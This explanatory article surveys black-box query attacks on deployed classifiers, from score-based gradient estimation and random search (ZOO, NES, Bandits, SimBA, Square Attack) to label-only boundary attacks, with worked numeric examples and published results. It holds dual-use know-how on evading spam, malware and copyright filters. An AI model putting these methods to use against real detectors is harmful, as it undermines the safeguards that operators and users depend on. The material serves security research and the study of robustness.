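# How attackers find a deployed classifier's mistakes by querying it

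## What the attacker looks for and what the classifier answers

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts emails into spam and legitimate mail, while an image classifier may choose among a thousand kinds of object. Many companies run classifiers that outsiders can reach through a paid programming interface (an API), an upload form or an inbox. Each time an outsider sends an input and sees the answer, that is one query. With enough queries, the outsider can search for inputs that the classifier gets wrong, without having a copy of the model. Researchers call this a black-box or query-based attack and have studied it mostly on image classifiers.

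### Scores, margin and decision boundary

Most classifiers compute a number for each class before picking a label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes how neural networks do this. The layers produce one raw number per class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into scores. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all, so the scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The label is the class with the highest score. People read the scores as probabilities, but the formula doesn't ensure that they are accurate.

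The margin is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class. If a photograph of a cat gets 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.10 for fox, the margin is 0.50. When the margin is below zero, the classifier returns a wrong label. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label changes, so the margin there is zero. Some attacks compute the margin from logits instead of probabilities. This changes the margin's size but not its sign.

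For example, a simple classifier might take three numbers as input, multiply them by the weights 2, −1 and 0.5, and add the results and a bias (a constant) of 0. If the sum is above zero, the label is A; otherwise it is B. The input (1, 1, 1) gives 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so its label is A. The two-class form of softmax, 1/(1 + e^−1.5), converts this sum into a score of 0.82 for A, which leaves 0.18 for B. The sum is also the margin between the two logits, and the decision boundary is the plane where 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ = 0.

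### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong even though its true class hasn't changed. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong class, which is harder.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an input. Papers mostly measure this change in two ways. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one coordinate, so a budget of 0.01 lets every pixel value move by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line length of the change. The same change can be much larger in ℓ2 than in ℓ∞. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, and shifting every one by 0.01 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.01 but an ℓ2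 distance of about 3.9. Carlini and Wagner use both measures and concede that neither perfectly captures what people perceive as similar.

If the attacker can change each coordinate of (1, 1, 1) by at most ε, they lower the three-weight classifier's output most by moving every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight. They lower the first and third coordinates and raise the second. The output then falls by 2ε + ε + 0.5ε, to 1.5 − 3.5ε, and reaches zero at ε = 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that for any linear model, the worst ℓ∞ change moves each coordinate by ε in a direction set by the sign of its weight, which shifts the output by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

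In ℓ2, the shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the distance as the output divided by the length of the weight vector. Here the distance is 1.5/√5.25, or about 0.65, and the nearest boundary point is roughly (0.43, 1.29, 0.86). This path changes the first coordinate most because its weight is largest, whereas the ℓ∞ attack changes all three by the same amount.

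Random changes are much less effective. With ε = 0.5, only one of the eight ways to move every coordinate up or down by the full amount changes the label. The gap between random and chosen changes widens as the number of coordinates grows. If the weights have average size m and the input has n coordinates, the worst change shifts the output by εmn, while the effects of random noise largely cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The worst change with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although people can still read digits changed by that much.

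Neural networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how well the small example applies to them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave linearly enough around an input for the same reasoning to explain their mistakes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found evidence against it, since networks were markedly less linear along the adversarial direction than along a random one. Even so, the sign-following attack works on many networks. The small example is a reliable guide to the geometry (margin, boundary, distance), but it doesn't show how steadily a real network's scores change as the input moves.

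The small budget is a laboratory convention. It lets researchers assume that the true class has stayed the same without asking a person to look at each image, and it makes results comparable. Real attackers don't have to keep their changes small. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automated copyright filter. The streamer can crop the picture, add a wide border or film a television screen, and viewers will put up with it. A malware writer can likewise change any part of the file that the program doesn't need. Gilmer and colleagues found few real situations in which a change has to be imperceptible, so they define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. Success rates within a small ε therefore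 measure how fragile a classifier is under one strict rule, and an attacker with more freedom may need far fewer queries, or none.

### Three senses of "the input that confuses it most"

One could say the attacker looks for the input that most confuses the classifier. "Most confuses" can mean at least three things, which lead to different inputs.

The attacker can look for the input with the highest loss within the budget. The loss grows as the score of the true class shrinks; the usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that score. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines the attack as this maximisation over a set of allowed changes. In the three-weight example with ε = 1, the highest-loss input is (0, 2, 0), which gives an output of −2 and lowers the true class's score from 0.82 to 0.12. A closely related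 goal is the lowest margin, which *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) uses with its sign reversed. Both goals pick the same input when there are two classes, but can pick different inputs when there are more.

Nobody can be sure of having found the highest loss for a real network, but this may not matter much to an attacker. Mądry and colleagues started gradient-based searches from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended at many different inputs, but the losses for any one image were close together, so an attacker can settle for one of these inputs.

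An attacker may instead look for the nearest misclassified input, without fixing a budget in advance. In the small example, this input lies just past the boundary point at ℓ2 distance 0.65. For a network, DeepFool replaces the classifier with a linear approximation, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. The method is not guaranteed to find the smallest change, but the changes it found for GoogLeNet, an image network, averaged only about 0.2% of the image's ℓ2 length.

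Biggio and Roli argue that a security test should look for the input with the highest loss, not the nearest input that causes a mistake. A minimal change measures how sensitive the model is, they say, but an attacker who can change the input more would rather make the largest change allowed and get a confident mistake. The argument seems right for anyone who gets one chance to submit the final input. The nearest-input goal still makes sense, though, when the service returns only a label and the attacker has no score to lower.

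"Most confusing" can also mean the input that the model is least sure of. Active learning, a family of methods for training a classifier with fewer labelled examples, uses this sense. In *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, Lewis and Gale (1994) had a text classifier select the news headlines whose estimated probability of belonging to a category was closest to 0.5, and a person would then supply the right label. Their method, which they called uncertainty sampling, cut the number of labels needed by up to 500-fold. For more than two classes, *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2021) measures uncertainty by the gap between the top two scores, which is the margin without its sign.

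An input of this kind need not be a mistake or be close to any particular input. In the small example, every point on the boundary plane scores 0.5, including (0, 0, 0) and (10, 20, 0). Some uncertain inputs have no right answer. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, recounts how Baum and Lang had a network generate handwritten characters for people to label, and many were hybrids that nobody could read. Adversarial examples, however, often get high scores for the wrong class. One of the networks that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked misclassified 89.4% of their altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

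A query attack searches for the input with the highest loss or the misclassified input nearest to a starting input. The search may pass through the region where the classifier's scores are even, since the decision boundary lies there, but the attacker is not looking for uncertainty. The attacker picks the inputs and the classifier answers, whereas in active learning the learner picks the inputs and a human answers.

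### What comes back from a query

"Asking" the classifier means sending inputs and reading the answers. An attacker who has the model's weights has a much easier job. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes the gradient, which gives how fast the loss rises or falls as each input coordinate changes, for all coordinates at once. In the three-weight example, this attacker reads the signs +, −, + from the gradient and needs nothing else. An attacker limited to queries has to infer the same information from the answers, for instance by estimating the gradient from changes in the scores.

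How hard that is depends on what the service returns. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, distinguish three levels:

- All scores. The service returns a number for every class. This is plausible when there are few classes, or when a customer runs an encrypted model on their own hardware.
- The top few scores. Google's Cloud Vision service draws on tens of thousands of possible labels and returns scores only for the likeliest. The models of Clarifai, another image-recognition company, return at most 200.
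- The label alone. A face-recognition tool may report just "match" or "no match".

Suppose the attacker lowers the first coordinate of (1, 1, 1) to 0.9. The output falls to 1.3 and the score for A falls from 0.82 to 0.79. An attacker who sees scores learns from one extra query that this was a step in the right direction. If the classifier returns only labels, the answer is A both times, and the attacker has to find the boundary before small steps give any information. A top-few list gives more information than a label but less than the full set of scores. An attacker who wants a particular wrong class can't see its score unless that class is on the list.

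Score-based attacks use the returned scores, while label-only attacks, which many papers call "decision-based" or "hard-label", use only the returned label. Suya and colleagues consider the top-few setting the most likely one for deployed services, but they found only one attack designed for it.

Rate limits, fees and the risk of being noticed also limit how often an attacker can query a service. The query budget is the largest number of queries an attacker may make for one input, and the attack success rate is the share of test inputs for which the attack finds an adversarial example within its budgets. Some attackers, such as a malware author with no access to the victim's detector, cannot query the target at all before attacking. They have to rely on transfer, which means that an adversarial example made on a substitute model the attacker owns often fools the target too.

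Even a query-only attacker starts with some knowledge. Biggio and Roli point out that anyone attacking an image service knows the inputs are pixels and roughly what the classes are. The attacker has to know at least what kind of features the classifier uses. For example, inserting code that never executes would not change the answer of a malware detector that analyzes what a program does when it runs.

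### From spam filters to neural networks

The first targets were spam filters. At a conference in January 2004, the programmer John Graham-Cumming explained how to beat one by trial and error. According to a BBC article quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, each time with some random words added, and trained a second filter on the copies that got through to learn which words had helped. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, likened the spammer's task to getting a black box to give a particular output. They tried a cruder attack that used no feedback and simply added common English words to a short spam message. With 100 added words, the filter SpamBayes classified 943 of 1,000 copies as legitimate and the rest as unsure, while a second filter, CRM114, caught every copy. In the same period,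 Dalvi and colleagues, and then Lowd and Meek, worked out attacks on linear spam filters that altered the words with the largest weights first, much as in the three-weight example. Lowd and Meek also supplied a theory of how many queries such a search needs.

For some years, many researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer than linear ones. Šrndić and Laskov reported in 2013 that their strongest attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files had worked on only 0.025% of the files. Biggio, Roli and their co-workers soon used gradients to evade nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks, and Biggio and Roli later observed that the earlier PDF attack was suited to linear models. Szegedy and colleagues found the same phenomenon while studying what image networks had learned. They expected that changing a label would require visible alterations to the object or its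 background, but found that changes people could hardly see were enough. All of this gradient work assumed access to the weights of either the target model or a substitute. Query attacks on neural networks followed in 2016 and 2017. The first used substitute models trained on the target's answers, and later ones searched directly using the returned scores or only the labels.

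## Finding the input from confidence scores

An attacker who sees scores can compute the margin after every query and look for changes to the input that lower it. The attacker can estimate the gradient from small changes in the scores and then step downhill, much as an attacker with the weights would. Alternatively, the attacker can use random search, trying a random change, keeping it if the margin falls, and discarding it otherwise. Gradient estimation came first for neural networks, but random search needs fewer queries on the usual image tests.

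### Measuring one coordinate at a time

Suppose the attacker doesn't know the weights of the three-weight classifier and sees only its scores. Softmax divides every score by the same sum, so the logarithm of one score minus the logarithm of another equals the difference between their logits. At (1, 1, 1) the scores are 0.8176 and 0.1824, and the difference between their logarithms is 1.5, which is the margin between the logits. Four queries are then enough to find the gradient:

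- (1, 1, 1) gives a margin of 1.5.
- (1.1, 1, 1) gives 1.7, so the slope along the first coordinate is (1.7 − 1.5)/0.1 = 2.
- (1, 1.1, 1) gives 1.4, so the second slope is −1.
- (1, 1, 1.1) gives 1.55, so the third slope is 0.5.

This method is called finite differences. Moving each coordinate by 0.5 against the sign of its slope gives the input (0.5, 1.5, 0.5), where the margin is −0.25 and the label is B.

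The method needs one query per coordinate plus one for the starting point. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 coordinates, so a single gradient would take 150,529 queries. One gradient is rarely enough, because a neural network's gradient changes as the image changes, and the attacker has to measure it again after each step.

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) made finite differences workable on large networks by measuring only part of the gradient at a time. The name stands for "zeroth order optimization", which means optimization using only a function's values. The attack picks 128 coordinates at random and measures the slope along each with two queries, one slightly above its current value and one slightly below. It then moves those coordinates and picks another 128. For large images, it searches over a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 colour pixels, which has only 3,072 coordinates,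 and enlarges the pattern to fit the image. When progress slows, it can switch to a finer pattern and concentrate on the regions that have changed most so far.

ZOO still used many queries. In one test, the attack started from a photograph that the image network Inception v3 labelled "bagel" with a score of 97%, and tried to change the label to "grand piano", which started with a score of 0.0006%. It succeeded after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries, counting two per coordinate. Without the gradual switch to finer patterns, it had not succeeded after 20,000 rounds.

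### Measuring random directions

The attacker can instead change all the coordinates at once along a random direction u and see how the margin responds. Averaging over m such directions gives an estimate of the gradient:

g ≈ (1/m) Σ [f(x + μu) − f(x)]/μ · u

Here f is the margin, μ sets the size of the test step, and the entries of u are usually independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The fraction is the slope along u. Multiplying it by u assigns the slope to the coordinates in proportion to how far each one moved. Much of this assignment is wrong because all the coordinates moved together, but the errors vary between directions and tend to cancel.

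In the three-weight classifier, an attacker could test two directions with entries of ±1. The slope is 1.5 along (1, 1, 1) and 2.5 along (1, −1, −1). Multiplying each direction by its slope gives (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) and (2.5, −2.5, −2.5), and the estimate is their average, (2, −0.5, −0.5). The third sign is wrong, but that coordinate has the smallest weight. An attacker who follows these signs reaches the boundary at ε = 0.6 instead of 0.43, after three queries instead of four. The method saves only one query here, but it can save far more when the input has 150,528 coordinates.

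After each estimate, the attacker takes a projected step. For an ℓ∞ budget, they move every coordinate by a small amount η against the sign of its estimated slope, then clip any coordinate that has gone more than ε from its original value or outside the valid pixel range. They then draw new directions at the new point and repeat.

Increasing the number of directions, m, makes each gradient estimate more accurate but leaves fewer steps within the query budget. When m is much smaller than the number of coordinates n, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly √(m/n). With 50 directions and 150,528 coordinates, it is about 0.02, so the estimate is almost perpendicular to the gradient. Quadrupling m only doubles the cosine and cuts the number of steps to a quarter.

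Choosing μ also involves a tradeoff. A small μ measures the slope close to the current point, but the scores may change too little to see. If the three-weight service rounds its scores to two decimals, raising the third coordinate by 0.1 leaves the score at 0.82, and the third weight appears to be zero. Raising it by 0.5 increases the score to 0.85. In a neural network, though, a larger step averages the slope over a wider region, where it may differ from the slope at the current point.

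In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) used this estimator, which they took from a family of methods called natural evolution strategies (NES), to build an attack. They chose random directions in opposite pairs and compared f(x + μu) with f(x − μu), which makes the estimate less noisy. Each estimate used 50 queries, with μ set to 0.001. The median targeted attack on Inception v3 took 11,550 queries, or 231 steps. They reported needing 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks, though they didn't compare their attack directly with ZOO because the two use different measures of the size of a change.

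An attack can succeed with a poor estimate of the gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, tested how much of the gradient an attacker needs. They gave a randomly chosen 20% of the coordinates the correct sign, set the rest at random, and took one step with ε = 0.05. More than 60% of the images changed label. Half of the random signs are right by chance, so about 60% were right in total. On a linear model, that would produce a fifth of the largest possible shift in the output.

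### Using earlier gradients and neighbouring pixels

*Prior Convictions* also examines whether a better estimator exists. With far fewer queries than coordinates, the NES estimate nearly coincides with the least-squares estimate, which is the best in a standard statistical sense if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. But an attacker does know that successive gradients in an attack are similar, with a cosine of about 0.9 between one step and the next. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar slopes, so a blurred gradient still points in roughly the same direction as the real one.

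Ilyas and colleagues used both facts in an attack they called Bandits, after bandit optimization, in which a player sees only the result of the move they made. The attack keeps a guess v of the gradient. In each round, it makes two variants of v by adding and subtracting a small random vector. It tests each variant with one query, by moving the image slightly in that direction, and then shifts v towards the variant that brought the image closer to being misclassified. It then moves the image a step along v and carries v over to the next round. To use the similarity between neighbouring pixels, the attack gives one value to each tile of 6 by 6 pixels, which cuts the number of unknowns by a factor of 36.

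Both kinds of prior knowledge helped. With a limit of 10,000 queries and an ℓ∞ bound on the perturbation, NES failed on 22.2% of images when attacking Inception v3. Carrying over earlier gradients lowered the failure rate to 11.6%, and adding the tiles lowered it to 4.6%. On the images that NES could also solve, the full method averaged 703 queries, compared with 1,735 for NES.

### Trying changes and keeping the ones that work

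Random search asks less of each query. The attacker only needs to know whether the margin went down, not by how much.

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) presents such an attack, SimBA, written in fewer than 20 lines of code. It picks a direction at random from a fixed list, adds a step in that direction, and keeps the change if the score of the true class falls. Otherwise it tries subtracting the step, and if that doesn't lower the score either, it drops the direction. On the three-weight classifier with a step of 0.6, the attack queries the starting input and then tries (1.6, 1, 1), which it rejects because A becomes more likely. It accepts (0.4, 1, 1), which lowers the margin to 0.3. Next it tries (0.4, 1.6, 1), where the margin is −0.3 and the label is B. The attack has changed the label in four queries without estimating any of the weights.

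The directions on the list are perpendicular to each other and SimBA uses each one at most once, so no step undoes another. It also means that T accepted steps of length s change the input by an ℓ2 distance of s√T. Guo and colleagues used steps of length 0.2, so 400 accepted steps give a distance of 4.

The attack's performance depends heavily on the list of changes it tries. In the simplest list, each change alters one colour value of one pixel. SimBA-DCT instead uses smooth waves that spread over the whole image, taken from the low-frequency end of the discrete cosine transform (also used in JPEG compression). In a test on ResNet-50, another image network, adding or subtracting a wave lowered the true class's score for 98% of the waves, against 73% of the single-pixel changes. In targeted attacks, SimBA-DCT needed a median of 4,854 queries, against 7,038 for the pixel version. However,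 it failed on about 2.5% of images even after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on every image. Some images apparently cannot be made adversarial with smooth waves alone.

A more sophisticated list of directions may not help much. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) built one from real gradients, and that list did no better overall than well-tuned waves.

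### Why square patches work

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, kept the accept-or-reject rule but proposed much larger changes. The ℓ∞ version works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each colour channel of each stripe shifted by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. In each colour channel, set the whole square to +ε or −ε relative to the original image.
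3. Query the result and keep it if the margin has fallen.
4. Repeat with new squares, making them smaller on a fixed schedule, until the label changes or the budget runs out.

Every image Square Attack tries uses nearly the full perturbation budget at every pixel, as does the worst-case ℓ∞ perturbation of a linear classifier's input. Square Attack can overwrite an earlier square with a later one, whereas SimBA cannot undo the small steps it adds.

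The square shape suits convolutional networks, whose first layer slides small filters over the image. A filter responds most strongly when the change covers its whole window. If the attacker may change 36 pixels and the filters are 3 by 3, a 6 by 6 square contains 16 complete windows, a 4 by 9 rectangle 14, and a 2 by 18 strip none. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that no shape of the same area contains more complete windows than a square. This argument covers only the first layer, but their experimental results are consistent with it. On ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05, the attack averaged 73 queries with squares, 93 with rectangles, and 339 with the same number of scattered pixels. Giving each pixel in the square its own random sign raised the average to 153.

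The squares start at 5% of the image's area, and the schedule halves that share eight times over 10,000 queries. In a 224 by 224 image, the side of the square shrinks from 50 pixels to 18 after 200 queries and to 3 by the end. The squares shrink for much the same reason that steps are shortened in gradient descent. Early on, almost any large change may help. Later, a large square would overwrite many pixels that already lower the margin, so most proposals would fail, but a small square can still improve one area without changing the rest.

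### What the original papers reported

The table gives each method's result on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. "Bandits" here means the version that uses both kinds of prior knowledge.

| Attack | Source | Network | Goal and size of change | Query limit | Success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Chen and colleagues | Inception v3 | untargeted, average ℓ2 1.20 | 384,000 | 88.9% | no average given |
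| NES | Ilyas and colleagues | Inception v3 | targeted, ℓ∞ 0.05 | 1,000,000 | 99.2% | median 11,550 |
| Bandits | Ilyas and colleagues | Inception v3 | untargeted, ℓ∞ | 10,000 | 95.4% | mean 1,117 |
| SimBA | Guo and colleagues | ResNet-50 | untargeted, average ℓ2 3.98 | about 20,000 | 98.6% | mean 1,665 |
| SimBA-DCT | Guo and colleagues | ResNet-50 | untargeted, average ℓ2 3.06 | about 20,000 | 97.8% | mean 1,283 |
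| Square Attack | Andriushchenko and colleagues | Inception v3 | untargeted, ℓ∞ 0.05 | 10,000 | 99.7% | mean 197 |
| Square Attack | Andriushchenko and colleagues | ResNet-50 | untargeted, ℓ∞ 0.05 | 10,000 | 100% | mean 73 |

The rows show the general trend, but they can't be used to rank the methods because the tests differed. NES was tested on the harder, targeted task, ZOO and SimBA had no fixed perturbation budget, and ℓ2 and ℓ∞ results can't be converted into each other. Averages that count only successful attacks can also mislead, because succeeding on more of the hard images raises a method's average. In the ℓ2 tests on ResNet-50 with a budget of 5, Square Attack averaged 616 queries and SimBA-DCT 582, but SimBA-DCT failed on 12.7% of images and Square Attack on only 0.7%. On the images where Square Attack, SimBA-DCT and Bandits all succeeded, Square Attack averaged 287 queries and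 SimBA-DCT 563.

Query counts also vary widely when rival teams rerun the same attack. Guo and colleagues ran Bandits with its default settings on ResNet-50 and measured an average of 5,251 queries in ℓ2. The paper that introduced Bandits had reported 993 on the same network, and Andriushchenko and colleagues later measured 939.

### Which methods lead now

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) makes a fairer comparison by running 29 query attacks, both score-based and label-only, in one framework on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs in ten classes). Among the score-based methods, an attack called MCG came first for both targeted and untargeted attacks, with PRGF close behind. Both get part of their information from a substitute model, so the attacker needs a suitable one.

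Among attacks that use only the target's answers, Square Attack was the best random search and SignHunter was the best gradient estimator. SignHunter estimates only the signs of the gradient, by flipping whole blocks of the image between +ε and −ε and then dividing them into smaller blocks. The methods ranked in the same order when Zheng and colleagues drew five different samples of 1,000 images.

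The benchmark covers attacks published from 2017 to 2023, and later papers give only scattered comparisons. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) replaced Square Attack's accept-or-reject rule with a more elaborate optimizer but kept its square-shaped proposals. On the first of three networks, the new optimizer failed on 1.2% of images and averaged 227 queries, compared with 0.3% and 197 for Square Attack. The shape of the proposals seems to matter more than how sophisticated the search is. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) used Square Attack as a strong reference method, which succeeded on all 100 images from each of three datasets.

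Newer work also uses the older searches as components. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) runs Square Attack and SimBA on the internal representation of an image generator instead of pixels. Square Attack is therefore still the baseline new methods need to outperform when an attacker has scores but no substitute model, although nobody has recently tested it as broadly as BlackboxBench did.

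### Where the search stalls

All these attacks rely on the scores changing when the input changes. Where the scores are nearly flat, gradient estimates are mostly noise, and small trial steps don't show which direction is better. Sharp bends in the scores also cause problems. *NATTACK* (2019) found that the NES attack worked much better on some networks than on others, and suggested that the gradient estimates become unstable where a network isn't smooth.

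Some defences flatten the scores around each input without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. Large random changes to the input can cross these flat regions. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a digit classifier trained with logit squeezing, a method that keeps the logits small, using ε = 0.3. The classifier still got 65.7% of images right under SignHunter and 37.3% under Bandits, but only 2.6% under Square Attack. Random search can also get stuck. The convergence proof for a variant of Square Attack shows only that, on a smooth function, the search approaches a point where the gradient is close to zero, and the label there may still be correct.

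Saturated probabilities look flat even when the logits are changing steadily. At (6, 1, 2) the three-weight classifier has a margin of 12 between its logits, so the score for A is 0.999994. Lowering the first coordinate by 0.1 changes that score by about one part in a million, and a service that prints four decimals returns 1.0000 both times. But the score for B rises by 22%, from 0.0000061 to 0.0000075. Taking logarithms makes this change easy to see if the service returns enough digits. Chen and colleagues found the logarithm essential for ZOO because well-trained networks often give nearly all the probability to one class.

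Noise affects the two kinds of search differently. In a finite difference, the attacker divides both the signal and the noise by the test step μ, so a small step magnifies the noise. A larger μ will help but blurs the slope, and using more directions will help but takes more queries. In random search, a noisy score can make a bad change look good. Because the attack compares each new margin with the lowest one so far, one misleadingly low reading may also make it reject later changes that are real improvements. Defences that distort the returned scores try to exploit this accept-if-lower rule, which *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) states formally.

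A search can also waste queries by lowering the wrong quantity. Suppose a cat photograph scores 0.70 for cat and 0.20 for dog. A change that moves 0.10 from cat to dog cuts the margin between them by 0.20, while one that spreads the same 0.10 over a hundred other classes cuts it by only about 0.10. Cross-entropy loss depends only on the cat score, so it is the same after either change. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) describes how Square Attack normally heads for the nearest boundary because it uses the margin, but drifts without that guidance when it uses cross-entropy.

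Some images are far from any boundary. Zheng and colleagues found images on which all the attacks failed or all needed many queries, and their plots of the surroundings of such images showed that the boundaries were far away. The number of queries also depends on the network. ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, two newer designs, generally took more queries per success than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, and their boundaries looked smoother and less fragmented. The low query counts in the original papers come from older networks, so they probably understate how many queries an attacker would need against a newer one.

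## Finding the input from labels alone

When a service returns only a label, the attacker learns nothing from most queries far from the decision boundary. Duwe (2026), in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks*, calls the resulting search landscape rugged, because labels change abruptly, whereas scores shift a little with every small change to the input. Close to the boundary, however, the attacker can learn from a single label which side an input lies on.

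Label-only attacks therefore work in the opposite direction from score-based ones. They start from any input the classifier gets wrong, however different from the original, and find the decision boundary between the two inputs. Then they move along the boundary to bring the input closer to the original.

### Measuring distances by halving

A starting input is usually easy to find. An untargeted attack can try images of random noise, since the classifier has to give them some label and it's unlikely to be the original one. A targeted attack can start from an ordinary picture of the target class. The attacker then queries an equal blend of the original and the starting image. If the blend still gets the original label, the boundary lies between the blend and the starting image; otherwise, it lies between the blend and the original. The attacker continues by binary search, halving the remaining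 interval with each query.

Suppose the attacker searches for the three-weight classifier's boundary along each axis from (1, 1, 1), up to a distance of 4. Lowering the first coordinate by 4 gives B, so the boundary lies in that direction. Lowering it by 2 or 1 also gives B, but lowering it by 0.5 gives A, so the boundary is between 0.5 and 1 away. Nine halvings in total narrow the interval from a width of 4 to less than 0.01, around a distance of 0.75. The same procedure finds the boundary 1.5 away when the second coordinate rises and 3 away when the third falls.

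Each distance is inversely proportional to the size of the weight, so the attacker takes reciprocals of 0.75, 1.5 and 3 to get 1.33, 0.67 and 0.33. These have the same ratio, 4 : 2 : 1, as the sizes of the weights 2, −1 and 0.5. The direction in which each search found B gives the weight's sign. The attacker can't learn the absolute size of the weights from the labels, because multiplying all the weights by ten leaves every label unchanged, but doesn't need it to find the smallest change that reaches the boundary. The smallest ℓ∞ change is 1 divided by the sum of the reciprocals, or 1/2.33 = 0.43. The smallest ℓ2 change is 1 divided by the square root of the sum of their squares, or 1/1.53 = 0.65.

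This takes about 30 labels, with nine per axis for the halving and at least one per axis to find which way B lies. An attacker with scores needed four queries. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 coordinates, so ten labels for each would be about 1.5 million. This method would also fail on most images, because changing one colour value of one pixel rarely changes the label. Practical attacks instead change many coordinates together.

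### A random walk along the boundary

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the first label-only attack that worked on deep networks and ordinary photographs without a substitute model. Their Boundary Attack is a random walk that keeps only the steps on which the classifier is still wrong:

1. Start from a misclassified input, such as random noise.
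2. Take a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original the same, and query the result.
3. If the classifier still gets it wrong, take a small step towards the original and query again.
4. Keep the new input if it is still misclassified. Otherwise go back to the previous one and try another direction.

In the small example, the walk might have reached (0.25, 1, 1), which is on the boundary and 0.75 from the original. A sideways step to (0.28, 0.79, 1) gives A, so the attack discards it. Another sideways step, to (0.28, 1.21, 1), gives B. Moving this point 5% of the way towards the original gives (0.316, 1.1995, 1), which is still labelled B. These three queries have reduced the distance from 0.75 to 0.71.

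The attack also uses the labels to set the size of its steps. A boundary looks flat from close enough, so about half of all random sideways steps should stay on the wrong side. If far fewer than half do, the boundary curves within the length of a step, and the attack shortens the sideways steps. If about half or more do, it lengthens them. It adjusts the inward steps separately, according to how often they succeed. The inward steps shrink as the walk approaches the original, and the attack stops when they are close to zero.

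The method needs only a yes or no from the classifier, so an attacker can use criteria other than a wrong label. For example, the attacker could check whether the original class has dropped out of the top five, or whether a speech recognizer has made more than a certain number of errors.

Brendel and colleagues compared the final changes with those from attacks that use gradients. On ResNet-50, their median ℓ2 length was about 15% greater than for DeepFool and a third smaller than for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Given enough queries, a label-only attacker can therefore find changes about as small as an attacker with the weights can. The label-only attack averaged 1.2 million queries per image on ResNet-50, whereas DeepFool ran the network forwards seven times and backwards 37 times. Many of those queries went into the last small reductions. In a targeted attack that started from a photograph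 of a Dalmatian, the image looked entirely like a cat after about 10,000 queries, though the network still classified it as a Dalmatian.

Flat scores can stall a score-based search, but they don't affect one that uses only labels. Multiplying the three weights by 100 would push the score for A at (1, 1, 1) to 1.0000, but the boundary wouldn't move. Defensive distillation, an early defence, has a similar effect on a neural network: it makes the logits so large that the scores saturate at 0 and 1. Goodfellow and colleagues' sign-following attack failed completely on two distilled networks that Brendel and colleagues trained. The Boundary Attack still succeeded on both, with changes 8% longer than on the undefended network for handwritten digits and about 50% longer for CIFAR-10.

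### Estimating which way the boundary faces

The Boundary Attack discards any sideways step that lands on the wrong side of the boundary, although the result gives some information about how the boundary is tilted. HopSkipJump, published in 2020, uses this information.

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, describe the method alongside its main rivals. HopSkipJump first finds a point on the boundary by binary search. It then adds n small random changes r₁, …, rₙ to that point, one at a time, and queries each result. The estimate of the best direction is

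δ = (1/n) Σ zᵢ · rᵢ

where zᵢ is +1 if the classifier gets the changed input wrong and −1 if it gets it right. Each random direction counts positively if it leads into the misclassified region and negatively if it leads out. This is the averaging over random directions that score-based attacks use, with the measured slope replaced by a sign.

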